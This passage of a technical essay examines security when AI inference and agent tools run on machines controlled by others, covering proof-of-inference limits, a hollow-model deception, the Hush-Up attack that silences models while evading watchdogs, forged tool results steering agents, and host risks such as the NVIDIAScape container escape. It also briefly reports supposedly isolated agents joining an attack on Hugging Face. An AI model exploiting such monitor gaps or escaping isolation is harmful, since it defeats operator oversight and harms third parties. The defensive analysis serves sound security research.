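Proving that a model was run correctly is slow. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate proof for each layer so that many machines can work in parallel. The proofs are small, about 83 KB in total for a 12-layer model, but the largest complete layer that Wang measured was only 128 numbers wide and took 94 seconds to prove. For GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide and has 124 million parameters, Wang projects that proving one pass through the model would take about 14 minutes on a single graphics processor, or 2 minutes on twelve. The Qwen model that Darkbloom offers has about 280 times as many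 parameters.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, checked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's computation by having the host prove only part of it. The host first commits to the intermediate results at the boundaries of all 163 parts of the model. It then proves the first and last parts and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a server with 2 TB of memory, far more than a gaming PC has, and verification took 46 seconds.

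If one of the other 161 parts is wrong, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9%. The chance of catching the same fault in k independent audits is

1 − (1 − 3/161)^k

and reaches 95% after 160 audits, or about 56 hours of proving. The random choice must also come from outside, after the host has committed. If the host can work out in advance which parts it will have to prove, it can keep changing its commitment until the bad part escapes. On GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

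Converting the model to integers also changes it. Lim and Yong tested an integer version of the smaller TinyLlama, and its most likely next token matched the ordinary version's at about 85% of positions. A proof about the integer version therefore doesn't show that the host's faster, ordinary version produced the reply. The operator would have to use the integer version's replies and accept any loss of quality.

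A valid proof can also mislead a customer about the size of the model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, start from the fact that a provider with private weights can choose whatever weights it likes before committing to them. Each block of a transformer adds its result to its input:

x → x + F(x)

A residual block computes x + F(x), so if all the weights inside F are zero, the block returns x unchanged. A provider can therefore take a 6-layer model, add six such layers, and advertise a 12-layer one. It runs only the first six layers when serving customers. If someone asks for a proof, it proves the 12-layer computation, which gives the same answer. A second method makes the model look wider by storing several copies of each vector and merging them at the end.

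Gong and colleagues combined both methods to present a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 as one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. This hollow model ran as fast as the small one. An honest model of the advertised size took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token of its reply. Proofs for the hollow and honest models took almost the same time to produce, and the verifier accepted both.

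This does not affect open models, because a customer can calculate the commitment from the published weights and see that a hollow copy doesn't match. Rented Macs that run only open models are therefore safe from it. It could hurt a firm that pays for a large private model, although the firm might notice if it tests the model's quality. Gong and colleagues accept that such tests may detect extreme exaggeration.

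### Silencing a model within the tolerance

In split inference, a worker can ruin a reply with changes no bigger than the ordinary differences between machines. Shi, Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Blind Spots of Detection* (November 2026) with an attack called Hush-Up. They split each of three open models among five workers, made one worker malicious, and had that worker stop the model before it could answer.

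The attack works in three steps:

1. The attacker measures how much honest machines differ. Shi and colleagues ran 160 prompts on two types of NVIDIA processor and recorded the relative difference in the worker's output, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. They took the 90th percentile as the attacker's limit: 0.46% for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.88% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 0.38% for Gemma-4-31B.
2. When a prompt's activations arrive, the attacker computes the honest output h and searches for a small change δ, within that limit, that makes the model as likely as possible to produce its end-of-reply token. The weights are public, so the attacker can run the later layers and calculate which changes help most.
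3. The attacker sends h + δ to the next worker. It needs to do this only once, while the model reads the prompt, because the later workers cache the results and use them for every token of the reply.

Some models begin every reply with a fixed header, which makes them harder to stop at the first token. The attacker can then target the position just after the header, using a made-up prompt of the same length to estimate the header's activations.

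Shi and colleagues tested the attack on 30 problems from each of three sets, covering mathematics, programming and following instructions. Without the attack, the models succeeded on 70.83–98.33% of attempts, depending on the model and the problem set. The attack reduced the average success rate to 2.96%, and 92.31% of replies ended within 30 tokens. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The attack worked from every position in the chain and on three types of graphics processor, and a change calculated on one type also worked on the others.

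Four watchdogs then examined the attacked runs. The researchers made attribution easier by showing the watchdogs which worker's output to test. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that the watchdog accepted, the percentage in which it identified the malicious worker, and the percentage that it rejected but attributed to an honest worker or to nobody.

| Watchdog | Qwen | Muse | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
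| TOPLOC | 52 / 0 / 48 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| SENTINEL | 4 / 0 / 96 | 98 / 0 / 2 | 32 / 6 / 62 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 / 0 / 99 | 1 / 0 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| TAO | 4 / 0 / 96 | 52 / 0 / 48 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the watchdog never identified the malicious worker. The deviation was small enough to pass the check where the attacker introduced it, then grew as honest workers processed it. Activation-DiFR rejected nearly every attacked run, so an operator using it would at least know to discard the result. SENTINEL, which Shi and colleagues had adapted from a method for monitoring training, also rejected 88% of honest Qwen runs, so its rejections are less informative.

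TAO's success with Gemma seems to depend on a peculiarity of that model. Honest machines running Gemma differ mostly in a few of the numbers in each vector, and TAO checks the pattern of the errors as well as their size. An attacker who imitated the pattern might escape detection, though nobody has tested this. When the attacker was further along the chain, TAO's success rate with Gemma ranged from 30% to 100%.

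The attack could be worse for an agent than for a chat. An empty reply contains no tool call, so the runtime may take it to mean the task is finished, and the agent could stop halfway and report success. The runtime should treat an empty reply as an error and retry with different workers. If the coordinator assigns workers at random, the malicious one will keep appearing in failed runs, and the operator could identify it from those records even when every watchdog fails, though this would take much longer if it attacked rarely.

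Hush-Up also takes a lot of computation. The attacker has to run all the later layers, and the published settings allow for 400 rounds of optimisation per prompt. A volunteer with one gaming graphics card would struggle to do this for a 27-billion-parameter model, especially with an agent's long context, and the delay might reveal the attack. An attacker who rented data-centre processors would have less trouble.

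It is unclear whether a worker could use the same tolerance to make a model write a particular tool call. Shi and colleagues tested only early stopping. They cite a 2026 theoretical result by Or Zamir that deviations small enough to pass a check at every layer can steer a network's final output towards an arbitrary target. Zamir's result doesn't show how easy the attack would be on a real language model.

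### When an audit deters cheating

An operator who can't check everything can check a random share of requests and penalise the owners who fail. Suppose an owner gains g by cheating on one request, and the operator audits each request with probability q. Suppose also that an audit always reveals cheating, and that the owner then loses the gain and pays a penalty L. On average, cheating brings in (1 − q)g and costs qL, so it doesn't pay if

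qL > (1 − q)g

or, rearranged, q > g / (g + L).

In a hypothetical example, an owner who saves 2 cents by running a smaller model, and would lose $5 if caught, has no reason to cheat once the chance of being caught, q, exceeds 0.02/5.02, or about 0.4%. Tom's Hardware gave earnings of $1.23 a day for Darkbloom. At that rate, $5 is about four days' income, so a network could hold that much back from each owner.

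Real audits miss some cheating. If an audit detects a bad reply with probability d, then q in the condition becomes qd. IMMACULATE's worst detection rate for a substituted model was 42%, and at that rate the operator would have to audit about 1% of requests. Its worst rate for FP8 was 1.3%, which raises the share to 31%.

Deterrence fails when the agent can reach something valuable. Suppose a forged tool call would earn the owner $10,000 and the operator audits 5% of requests. Even if every audit catches forgery before the agent acts, the penalty must exceed 0.95 × $10,000 / 0.05, or $190,000, which is more than 400 years of income from the Mac. If the audit comes after the agent has acted, the owner keeps the money even when caught, and the penalty must exceed $200,000. An anonymous owner would abandon the account rather than pay.

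Honest owners would also refuse such terms. If an audit wrongly fails one honest reply in 100,000, a $190,000 penalty costs an honest owner an average of 9.5 cents per request. At a hundred requests a day, the owner would lose an average of $9.50 a day, nearly eight times what the Mac earns. Hush-Up adds to this risk because a watchdog may blame an honest worker for someone else's attack.

If the operator kept the penalty at $5, it would have to audit 99.95% of requests to deter a $10,000 theft. It would have to rerun the model for almost every reply and finish each check before the agent acted.

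## Running tools on a machine someone else controls

The owner of the machine that runs an agent's tools could deceive the agent even if the operator could verify every token the model writes. Checks on inference work because the operator can run the same text through the same public weights elsewhere and compare the results. Tool calls often can't be checked this way, because their results depend on the files, installed packages, clock and network connections of one particular computer, all of which the machine's owner controls. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, warns that someone who controls the infrastructure beneath an agent can read its conversation history and silently change tool outputs before the model receives them.

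A tool host receives less than an inference host does, because it gets individual tool calls rather than the whole context. But the agent's actions take effect on the tool host, which often holds the credentials too.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example asks the office workstation to run a deployment script. The call arrives as text containing the tool's name and arguments. The owner can copy this text, and some arguments reveal a lot. When an agent creates a file, for instance, the arguments include the file's entire contents. Even if the connection is encrypted, the owner can also change the arguments before running the tool, with the same effect as a router that edits the call in transit. The owner can also delay the call until a more convenient time, or save it and run it again. Rerunning a test does no harm, but replaying last month's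 release command could put a version with a known security hole back on the live servers.

Next, the script loads its credentials. It might read a token from a file or from an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program. On an ordinary Linux machine, an administrator can read both. The token still works after someone copies it, so the agent gets no sign that this has happened. Encrypting the file protects the token only until the script decrypts it to send it. A security chip can hold a key that never leaves the chip, so the machine's owner can't copy it but may still be able to make the chip sign other requests.

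The owner also decides what happens when the command runs. They can replace the test program with another of the same name, or leave it alone and change the compiler, the clock or the network replies it receives. They can also stop the program halfway or never start it.

The files that a command leaves behind are equally exposed. The machine's owner can wait until the tests have passed, edit one file, and let the agent release the result. Git identifies each version of a project by a hash of its contents, so a runtime that keeps its own copy of the source can detect the edit by comparing hashes before the release. This doesn't verify the compiled program, which the firm could check only by compiling the same source on another machine, with a build process that always produces identical output.

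Finally, the workstation sends back the output. The owner can remove lines from it, resend old output, or make the output up. For this reason, Forough and colleagues list freshness, meaning that a result is timely and not a replay, as a separate security goal. Even a delay can cause damage. If the runtime retries after two minutes without a reply, the owner can make the agent deploy twice by withholding the reply to a successful deployment.

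### False results without instructions

A prompt injection from a web page has to contain an instruction, such as to send a file to a certain address, and a well-trained model may refuse to follow it. A forged tool result reaches the agent in the same place but needs no instruction. The agent reads a line such as "412 passed, 0 failed" to learn what happened, and often has no other way to find out.

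The machine's owner can steer the agent's later steps by choosing what its tools report. If a forged log shows that the disk is full, a sensible agent will delete something. A forged "permission denied" may lead it to request broader access, and a forged certificate error may lead it to turn off certificate checking. These are reasonable responses to what the model reads, so training it to resist manipulation would probably help only a little. The model might notice a crude forgery, such as a log in which a ten-minute test suite finishes in a second. But the owner has the real files and can use another language model to write a convincing log.

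Tracking where data came from doesn't solve this either. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that can tie an approval to the exact arguments of one call. The gate also traces whether the data in a call came from a protected source, and it doesn't treat a claim of approval inside a document as an approval. But it relies on an honest host to intercept calls and deliver genuine approvals. If it ran on the tool host, the machine's owner could interfere with both. If it ran elsewhere, a forged test log would still be correctly labelled as coming from the test tool on the workstation. The paper distinguishes a recorded tool result from its effect in the outside world.

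### The malicious host in the 1990s

Researchers faced much the same problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, which were programs that could stop partway through a task, move to another computer with their data, and continue there. Sending a small program to a large database could be more efficient than sending the database to the program. Mobile agents ran on other people's computers, though they contained no language model. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) describes a malicious host as a party that can execute someone else's agent and tries to attack it.

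*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes a hypothetical travel agency's program that visits the servers of United Airlines and American Airlines, compares fares and books a flight. American's server could raise United's fare in the program's memory. If American was cheaper, United's server could change the number of seats from two to 100. The program would then fill American's flight with unwanted bookings, forcing later customers to fly with United.

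Farmer and colleagues concluded that several desirable protections were impossible on an untrusted host:

- The agent's owner can't reliably tell whether the host has modified the interpreter, the program that runs the agent. A checking program on the same machine could be modified too, and trial runs are likely to miss a change that matters only in rare cases.
- Nobody can force the host to run the agent correctly, finish it, or send it on to the right place.
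- The agent can't keep secret any code or data that the host needs in order to run it. If it carries a usable key, "Someone will peek."

They made an exception for a host whose hardware and operating system the agent's owner has reason to trust, and attestation is meant to provide that reason. They thought it was easy to verify who wrote an agent's code and to encrypt the agent while it travels. An agent could also use its sender's public key to encrypt data it had collected, so that hosts it visited later could not read the data.

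These limits apply almost unchanged to a tool host. Farmer and colleagues advised that an agent should make critical decisions on a neutral, trusted host, which is now easier to do. A mobile agent had to travel there, whereas a language-model agent can keep its model and runtime on the operator's servers and send out only the tool calls. However, it still bases its decisions on results from the untrusted machine. In the airline example, the customer could expect each airline to be truthful about its own flights because it wanted her business, but an employee with a grudge has no such reason to report test results accurately.

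Farmer and colleagues also proposed checking whether an agent's state makes sense when it arrives at a new host. A runtime could similarly reject a test result with fewer tests than the day before. But Hohl pointed out that if a program keeps only the lowest price it has found, a host can change that price without creating any inconsistency for such rules to detect.

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin challenged the assumption that a host can always read what it runs. In their approach, which Hohl summarises, the agent's owner converts the agent into a program that works on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result. At the time this worked only for polynomials and similar functions. Modern homomorphic encryption can in principle handle any calculation, but *Cryptographic security for mobile code* explains that computing with encrypted functions works only if the host learns nothing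 about the result. If the host is to receive any output, the method needs a third party that is at least minimally trustworthy. Many shell commands are meant to change something on the host, and the workstation can't restart a server based on a result it can't decrypt. The approach could still suit a tool that only calculates, such as one that adds up encrypted sales figures and returns the total.

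Vigna (1998), in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, aimed to detect attacks after they happened. In Hohl's description, the host records every value that comes from outside the program while the agent runs. It then signs hashes of this record and of the agent's final state and sends them to the next host. If the agent's owner later suspects fraud, they request the full record, compare it with its signed hash, and rerun the program with the recorded values. A different final state proves that the host cheated.

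Suppose a program reads a number x, calculates m = x + 2, then reads a number k and adds it to m. If x is 5 and k is 2, an honest host records those inputs and returns m = 9. If a dishonest host records the same inputs but returns 12, a second run on the recorded inputs gives 9 and exposes the false result. But if the host records x = 8 and returns 12, the second run also gives 12, so the check passes even though the true value of x was 5.

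Hohl says these checks miss three kinds of attack. A host can lie about inputs, read the agent's data, or make the agent do something, such as buy goods, and then send on a clean copy that never did it.

The check in Vigna's scheme happens only after the agent has returned, and only if the owner is suspicious. Hohl's own protocol makes each host rerun the previous host's work before continuing. This roughly doubles the computation, reveals each host's inputs to the next, and fails if two consecutive hosts collude. Another proposal was to run every step on several hosts and compare the results by vote. Hohl thought this unrealistic because machines that hold the same data usually have the same administrator. Most offices have the same problem, since one IT department could alter the results on every workstation. *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit* describes another early system, whose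 audits would catch, with high probability, a host that claimed work it hadn't done, but not one that did the work and also copied a password.

### Vendors' models and customers' machines

Many coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, normally run the model in a vendor's cloud, while a program on the customer's machine executes the model's tool calls and returns the results as text. A customer who uses the agent for their own work is both operator and machine owner, so forging a test result would deceive only themselves.

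When an agent's operator and the machine's owner are different parties, their interests diverge. A company might run its agent on a contractor's laptop, or a software vendor might install a maintenance agent on a client's server and charge for each fault it repairs. The client could save money by making successful repairs look like failures. If the agent used the vendor's password to download updates, the client could also copy that password.

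Model vendors' protections mostly cover the tool call, not its result. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is in use, examines which vendors sign tool calls so that someone can later verify which model made a call and with what arguments. It credits Anthropic with doing so because of the signature on Claude's thinking blocks. That seems generous, since this signature lets Anthropic's interface recognise Claude's earlier reasoning but doesn't cover tool calls. OpenAI's strict mode checks the structure of a call but doesn't sign it, and Amazon's Bedrock keeps an audit log but doesn't sign each call.

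A perfect signature on the call could prove that Claude asked the workstation to run the tests, but the workstation's owner could still send back any result.

### Who signs the receipt

Several recent systems try to protect results with receipts, which are signed records of individual tool calls. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) gives a typical format:

R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

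The receipt contains hashes of the arguments and the result, the time t and a signature σ. If someone changes the result afterwards, it no longer matches the hash. *Verifiability-First Agents* claims that an agent can't act undetected because every valid call passes through the program that issues receipts. This may be true of a misbehaving agent, but the machine's owner can run commands without using that program. The owner may also be able to forge receipts, depending on who holds the signing key.

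In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent runtime holds the key. The system is meant to catch a model that misreports tool results, for example by claiming five emails when the tool returned three. Basu tested it on 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses, and added about 12 milliseconds. The 91% figure may be slightly too high, because the detection rates for the six equally common types of error average 87%.

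In responses that the system labelled "Fully Verified", 98.7% of claims were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool itself had returned wrong data. Basu warns that an attacker who controls a tool could exploit this to get false information labelled "Fully Verified". If the tool host is untrusted, using the label could therefore be worse than having no label. The benchmark planted its errors in the model's account of the tool results and treated the results themselves as correct, so it doesn't measure how well an agent copes with forged results.

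*Epistemic Guard* (2026) signs receipts in a separate process between the agent and its tools. The process offers no way to sign the model's own statements or text from untrusted tools. It stores the receipts in a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes in which changing any old entry also changes the top hash. This design should protect the record from a model that makes mistakes or is hijacked. But all the signing keys come from one master seed, so if the process runs on the tool host, an administrator can read the seed from memory and sign anything.

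In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) instead gives the key to the service that receives the agent's request. The protocol, called Sello, includes the operator's public encryption key in the token that the agent presents to the service. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the operator, signs it and publishes it in a public log, where the operator can find it by searching for a hash of the token. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of processing, excluding the network time to reach a real log.

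Sello would help the software firm when the workstation contacts the deployment service. If the employee at the workstation copied the token and used it from home, the service would publish a receipt for that deployment too, and the firm would find a release it hadn't ordered. But Sello wouldn't help with the tests, because the service that receives the call to run them is the workstation's own shell, and the employee could get at the signing key.

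Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and marks all seven as lacking a signature from the receiving service. This seems unfair to one of them, Signet, because Figuera also writes that Signet's tool server signs replies with its own key.

A Sello log may also be incomplete. A call that never reaches a service produces no receipt, and the company that runs the log could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. Submitting receipts to several independent logs would make it harder to withhold them. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

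### Proving that a program ran

An honest receipt for a program that really ran can still mislead. The result of a tool call can be written as

r = f(x, s)

where f is the program, x is the arguments that the runtime sent, and s is everything the program read from its surroundings, such as files, packages, the clock and replies from the network. A proof of execution shows that r = f(x, s) for some s. The operator also needs to know that s was genuine, which is the gap that Hohl found in Vigna's traces.

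This gap is more serious for some tool calls than for others. For a test suite, the firm already has the source code and can specify the exact version of every package, so the owner has little to lie about. The firm can also rerun the tests on a clean machine, much as Vigna proposed. But if the agent fetches the last hour of the workstation's logs, the firm has no other copy to check them against.

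| Tool call | What the operator can know in advance | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Source code and package versions | Run them again on another machine |
| Compile a release | Source code, package and compiler versions | Compile it elsewhere and compare hashes |
| Look up a package online | The website's address | Fetch the page from another machine |
| Deploy a release | The hash of the release | The deployment service's own records |
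| Read the workstation's logs | Little or nothing | None, unless another machine has a copy |

Basu uses similar checks for agents whose tool calls the runtime can't observe. The system fetches cited pages again and repeats calculations. It caught 78.4% of fabricated sources and added 200 to 500 milliseconds to each response. It can fail when a page has changed or a site blocks the request.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) assume that the machine running an agent is malicious. They cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Their framework, VET, uses a published description of the agent that lists its model and tools and specifies how to verify each one. A tool that runs locally might be verified by using a trusted execution environment (TEE) or by having several machines repeat the computation. Grigor and colleagues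 consider cryptographic proofs practical only for small programs.

One proposal for data from a website is to use notarised transcripts. The tool host and an outside notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the site, and neither can complete it alone. The notary can't read the text, but it signs a cryptographic commitment to the exchange. The tool host can then reveal selected parts to a verifier, and its owner can't forge a reply from the site.

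Notarisation is too slow and limited for most of a coding agent's traffic. In tests with short prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, it increased the response time from 1.8 seconds to 2.5 seconds for the first message and 6.6 seconds for the 32nd. By the 32nd message, notarised calls took more than three times as long as direct ones for four of the five models tested, although Grigor and colleagues say they typically take less than three times as long. Their notaries accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session, while a 100,000-token context is about 400 KB. Notarisation would be more useful for short queries, such as looking up a package in a vulnerability database.

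Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent to demonstrate VET. Anyone can verify that its market prices came from the data company CoinGecko and that Claude made each decision. Verification doesn't prove that the prices were right, and Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that outside services behave correctly. The machine's owner can also run the agent repeatedly and publish only the trade they like, or present an old proof as new.

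The owner of a tool host could select test results in the same way. Suppose a bug makes the test suite fail on 80% of runs. An owner who runs the suite ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one genuine pass to send back with a valid proof. If the runtime included a fresh random number in each request and the proof had to cover it, the owner couldn't reuse an old pass, but could still make several attempts before replying. A tight deadline would limit the number of attempts.

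### The false test run and the stolen token

Suppose the model on the software firm's rented Mac is honest, but the employee at the workstation is not. Customers have reported that the firm's website accepts expired passwords. The employee has an expired administrator password and wants it to keep working.

The agent writes a fix and a new test, and saves both on the workstation. The employee quietly undoes the fix. The new test should now fail, but the employee has replaced the test program with a script that always prints 412 passes in the usual format. The agent reads the result, marks the bug as fixed and runs the deployment script. The agent has followed its instructions correctly throughout, and the employee has not sent it any new ones.

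When the deployment script reads the token, the employee copies it. They can use it months later from a home computer, and the deployment service will accept their code as if the agent had sent it, unless the service also checks where requests come from. They can also immediately deploy a version that records customers' passwords, then restore the expected version ten minutes later. This is Hohl's attack with the clean copy. Anyone who looks afterwards will find the source code and live servers as the agent left them, and rerunning the tests will find nothing new. The deployment service's log would reveal the extra releases if someone at the firm reads it and the employee can't edit it.

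The firm could catch the false test run by comparing the source with its own copy and rerunning the tests on a machine the employee doesn't administer. If the suite takes ten minutes and the agent finishes ten tasks a day, the reruns take 100 minutes of computing time a day, which most firms can afford. The firm also has to compile the program on the second machine and finish the check before the release.

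The firm would then have a trusted machine with the source code and the build tools. That machine could also publish the release, so the workstation would no longer need the token. Farmer and colleagues expected much the same division of work for airline tickets. The travelling program would only reserve the seats, and the customer would pay separately with a key that stayed on their own machine.

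## Risks to the owner of the machine

People who share or rent out their computers run strangers' prompts, models and sometimes programs on them, often next to tax records, family photos or an employer's files. The danger to the owner depends mostly on whether the stranger sends text or code. An inference program only turns a prompt into more text, unless it has a flaw. A tool host runs commands that an agent chose, perhaps after reading a malicious web page, so it can receive hostile code even when the agent's operator means no harm.

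### The provider software

Before any customer's work arrives, the owner has to install the network's program and leave it running. The owner downloads and runs Darkbloom's install script with one line in the Terminal, and the script sets up a background service that restarts after a crash or reboot. Darkbloom doesn't require an administrator password, which limits what the service can do to macOS itself. But the service runs under the owner's account, which holds most of what people value on a laptop. macOS requires the owner's permission before a program opens the Documents folder, but not before it reads the login keys that developers usually keep in a hidden folder.

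The installer compares the download with a published hash and checks the developer's signature. However, Darkbloom's server also supplies the installer, so anyone who took over the server could remove these checks. Updates are safer because the program already on the Mac verifies the signature on each new version. To compromise an update, an attacker would need to steal Eigen Labs' signing key or tamper with the code before the company signs it. Either would affect every Mac that updated, much as the poisoned LiteLLM releases affected everyone who installed them.

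How much control owners have over updates is unclear. Darkbloom advertises automatic updates on its front page, but its current documentation describes an update command that the owner runs. Darkbloom's older guide, *Installing and setting up the provider agent*, describes a program that compares its inference packages with the coordinator's list at every start and replaces any that differ. Owners may have little choice in practice, because the coordinator sends public requests only to Darkbloom builds it has approved. An owner who keeps refusing updates will presumably stop earning.

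Block's *Mesh LLM*, the software behind Buzz's shared computing, has a one-line installer and an optional background service. The service has a setting that turns off self-updating, which suggests that it updates itself by default. The first command in the instructions joins a public mesh, so anyone who copies it may be serving strangers within minutes. Buzz is more restrictive because it shares machines only within a community.

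Update programs can have flaws of their own. In May, NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, warned about two unpatched flaws in the Windows updater for Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The advice was to turn off automatic updates but still install the latest version, which fixed a serious memory leak. An owner who rents out a PC for passive income is unlikely to follow such advice promptly.

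An attacker can also compromise the owner's machine through a model file. Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents* describes model files with hidden code that runs when somebody loads them. The code can steal cloud credentials or install a program for remote access, and the model then works normally. This mainly affects older formats that can store Python objects. Newer formats such as GGUF hold only weights and settings, but the program that reads them can still have bugs. On PAIR, a paired machine can start model downloads on another member's computer, so the owner of that computer also has to trust the models that other members choose.

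### Out of the container

Many services run customers' programs in containers. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a way out of containers that use NVIDIA graphics processors. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the processor. The attack works as follows:

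1. The attacker puts a library of malicious code in a container image and sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load a chosen library when it starts.
2. When the host starts the container, the toolkit runs a small setup program outside it, with administrator rights.
3. The setup program inherits the image's settings, including LD_PRELOAD, and starts in the container's own file system. It therefore finds the attacker's library, loads it, and runs the code as an administrator of the host.

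The file that builds the malicious image is three lines long. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 through the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published a security notice on 15 July. Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable. The entry in MITRE's public register of vulnerabilities includes a US government assessment from 18 July that lists no exploitation. The assessment came one day after Wiz published its method, so it provides little evidence about later exploitation.

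Wiz was mainly worried about cloud companies, where a malicious customer could steal other customers' data and models. On a rented gaming PC, the same attack would expose the owner's files. The malicious code arrives inside a job the owner has agreed to run, so closing the PC's network ports wouldn't help. A PC owner probably depends on the rental network to pass on security notices, while a cloud company has staff who watch for them.

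This was the second such flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit in about a year. Wiz concludes that containers are too weak to be the only barrier and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the virtualisation software to reach the host.

Darkbloom Sandbox, an add-on to Darkbloom, uses virtual machines to run approved GitHub Actions jobs, which automatically build and test software, on the same Macs that serve models. Darkbloom pauses inference while a job runs and still describes the whole system as an experimental research prototype. Stronger isolation can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

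### Into the home or office network

A virtual machine protects the files on the owner's computer, but a program inside it may still reach other devices on the same network. At home, it could reach a backup drive, a camera or the router's settings page. An office network may have file servers and test databases that accept connections from any computer in the building. An attacker could find these more useful than anything on the rented machine.

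A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but provider software avoids this by connecting from inside. Darkbloom needs only outgoing web connections. Mesh LLM connects members' computers directly, using iroh, a networking library that can get through home routers. McKelvey (2026) says that each machine identifies itself with a public key and that iroh authenticates every connection, so a random outsider can't simply connect. However, a member could exploit a flaw in the software on another member's computer, and the router would not block the attack.

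PAIR limits a member's reach by requiring a machine that receives a request to run it on its own engine rather than forward it to a third machine. The newest version also rejects peers without a recognised certificate and requires local engine addresses to be on the machine itself. PAIR still has no administrator, and any member can operate the others' engines. Malware that infects one laptop in the group may be able to do the same.

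Joining a group requires a six-digit PIN, which has a million possible values. An attacker making ten guesses a second would find it in about 14 hours on average, so the PIN protects the group only if it expires quickly or the number of guesses is limited. NVIDIA calls the PIN a convenience code and advises people to pair only over networks they trust, so a conference or café network would be a poor choice.

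Restricting a program's outgoing connections offers more protection than watching for suspicious ones. Docker's *Security model* describes agent sandboxes that each have their own kernel and, by default, block outgoing connections that the rules don't allow. An owner without such software can put the rented machine on the router's guest network, which usually can't reach other devices in the house. A guest network should work for Darkbloom, but not for PAIR unless every paired machine joins it and the router lets them communicate.

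### Open ports on model servers

Many people expose their machines without joining any network. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet without a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 were persistent and accounted for most of the activity, and these would be the most useful to an attacker.

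An intruder can use the machine's inference server to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, and the owner might notice only a louder fan. If this makes a PC draw an extra 300 watts around the clock, it would use an extra 216 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $37 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk because a server with tools can carry out privileged operations, and may do so for a stranger if it is exposed without proper authentication. About 48% of the servers in its survey advertised tool calling, but that figure probably overstates the danger, because in Ollama the label means only that a model can write tool calls. A separate agent runtime has to execute them. A stranger who asks an exposed server to delete a file usually gets back only text requesting the deletion. The risk is real where the owner has connected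 the server to a program that runs tools or searches private documents, but SentinelLABS couldn't count those cases from the label alone.

Websites tend to treat traffic from a household as human, so attackers like to route their own traffic through home connections. SentinelLABS worries that exposed servers with tools would let them do so. The risk depends on those tools, because an Ollama server that only generates text can't browse the web for an attacker.

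Anyone who can reach a server can also exploit its bugs. The memory leak that NewMaxx described, known as Bleeding Llama, was in the Ollama code that loads GGUF files. With three requests and no password, an attacker could read parts of the program's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the leak in February 2026, more than two months before the security company Cyera disclosed it. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed, well above the SentinelLABS total, perhaps because the number grew between the two counts or because the methods differed.

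PAIR reduces accidental exposure by taking over Ollama's usual port and moving Ollama to a port that only the same computer can reach. The shared port rejects unencrypted requests from other machines. But if Ollama is already running when PAIR starts, PAIR may not move it, so an owner who once opened Ollama to the internet should check that setting. Because PAIR also forwards requests from paired machines to the local engine, pooled workstations need a patched engine even if no outsider can reach them.

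Software that links several machines has had worse flaws. llama.cpp, another common program for running models at home, has an RPC server that lets one computer use another's processor. In 2024 researchers found that the server would read or write at any memory address a client sent, without checking it. An attacker who can do this can often take over the program. The developers fixed the flaws, but they have also warned users never to run the RPC server on an open network.

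Mesh LLM's project page describes a modified llama.cpp that uses RPC servers to split large models. According to McKelvey, all network traffic passes through iroh, which would keep outsiders from reaching those servers. In a private group, only invited members could then attack them. Authentication is a much weaker defence on the public mesh, because anyone can join.

vLLM, an inference server that companies often use, had a comparable problem in 2025. One optional method of connecting its servers accepted data in Python's pickle format from anyone who could reach the port, and pickle data can contain commands that run when a program loads it. PAIR added support for vLLM in its latest release and installs version 0.34.0 on Linux, long after the fix in 0.8.5. An owner who installed vLLM separately could still have an old copy.

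### Data left in memory

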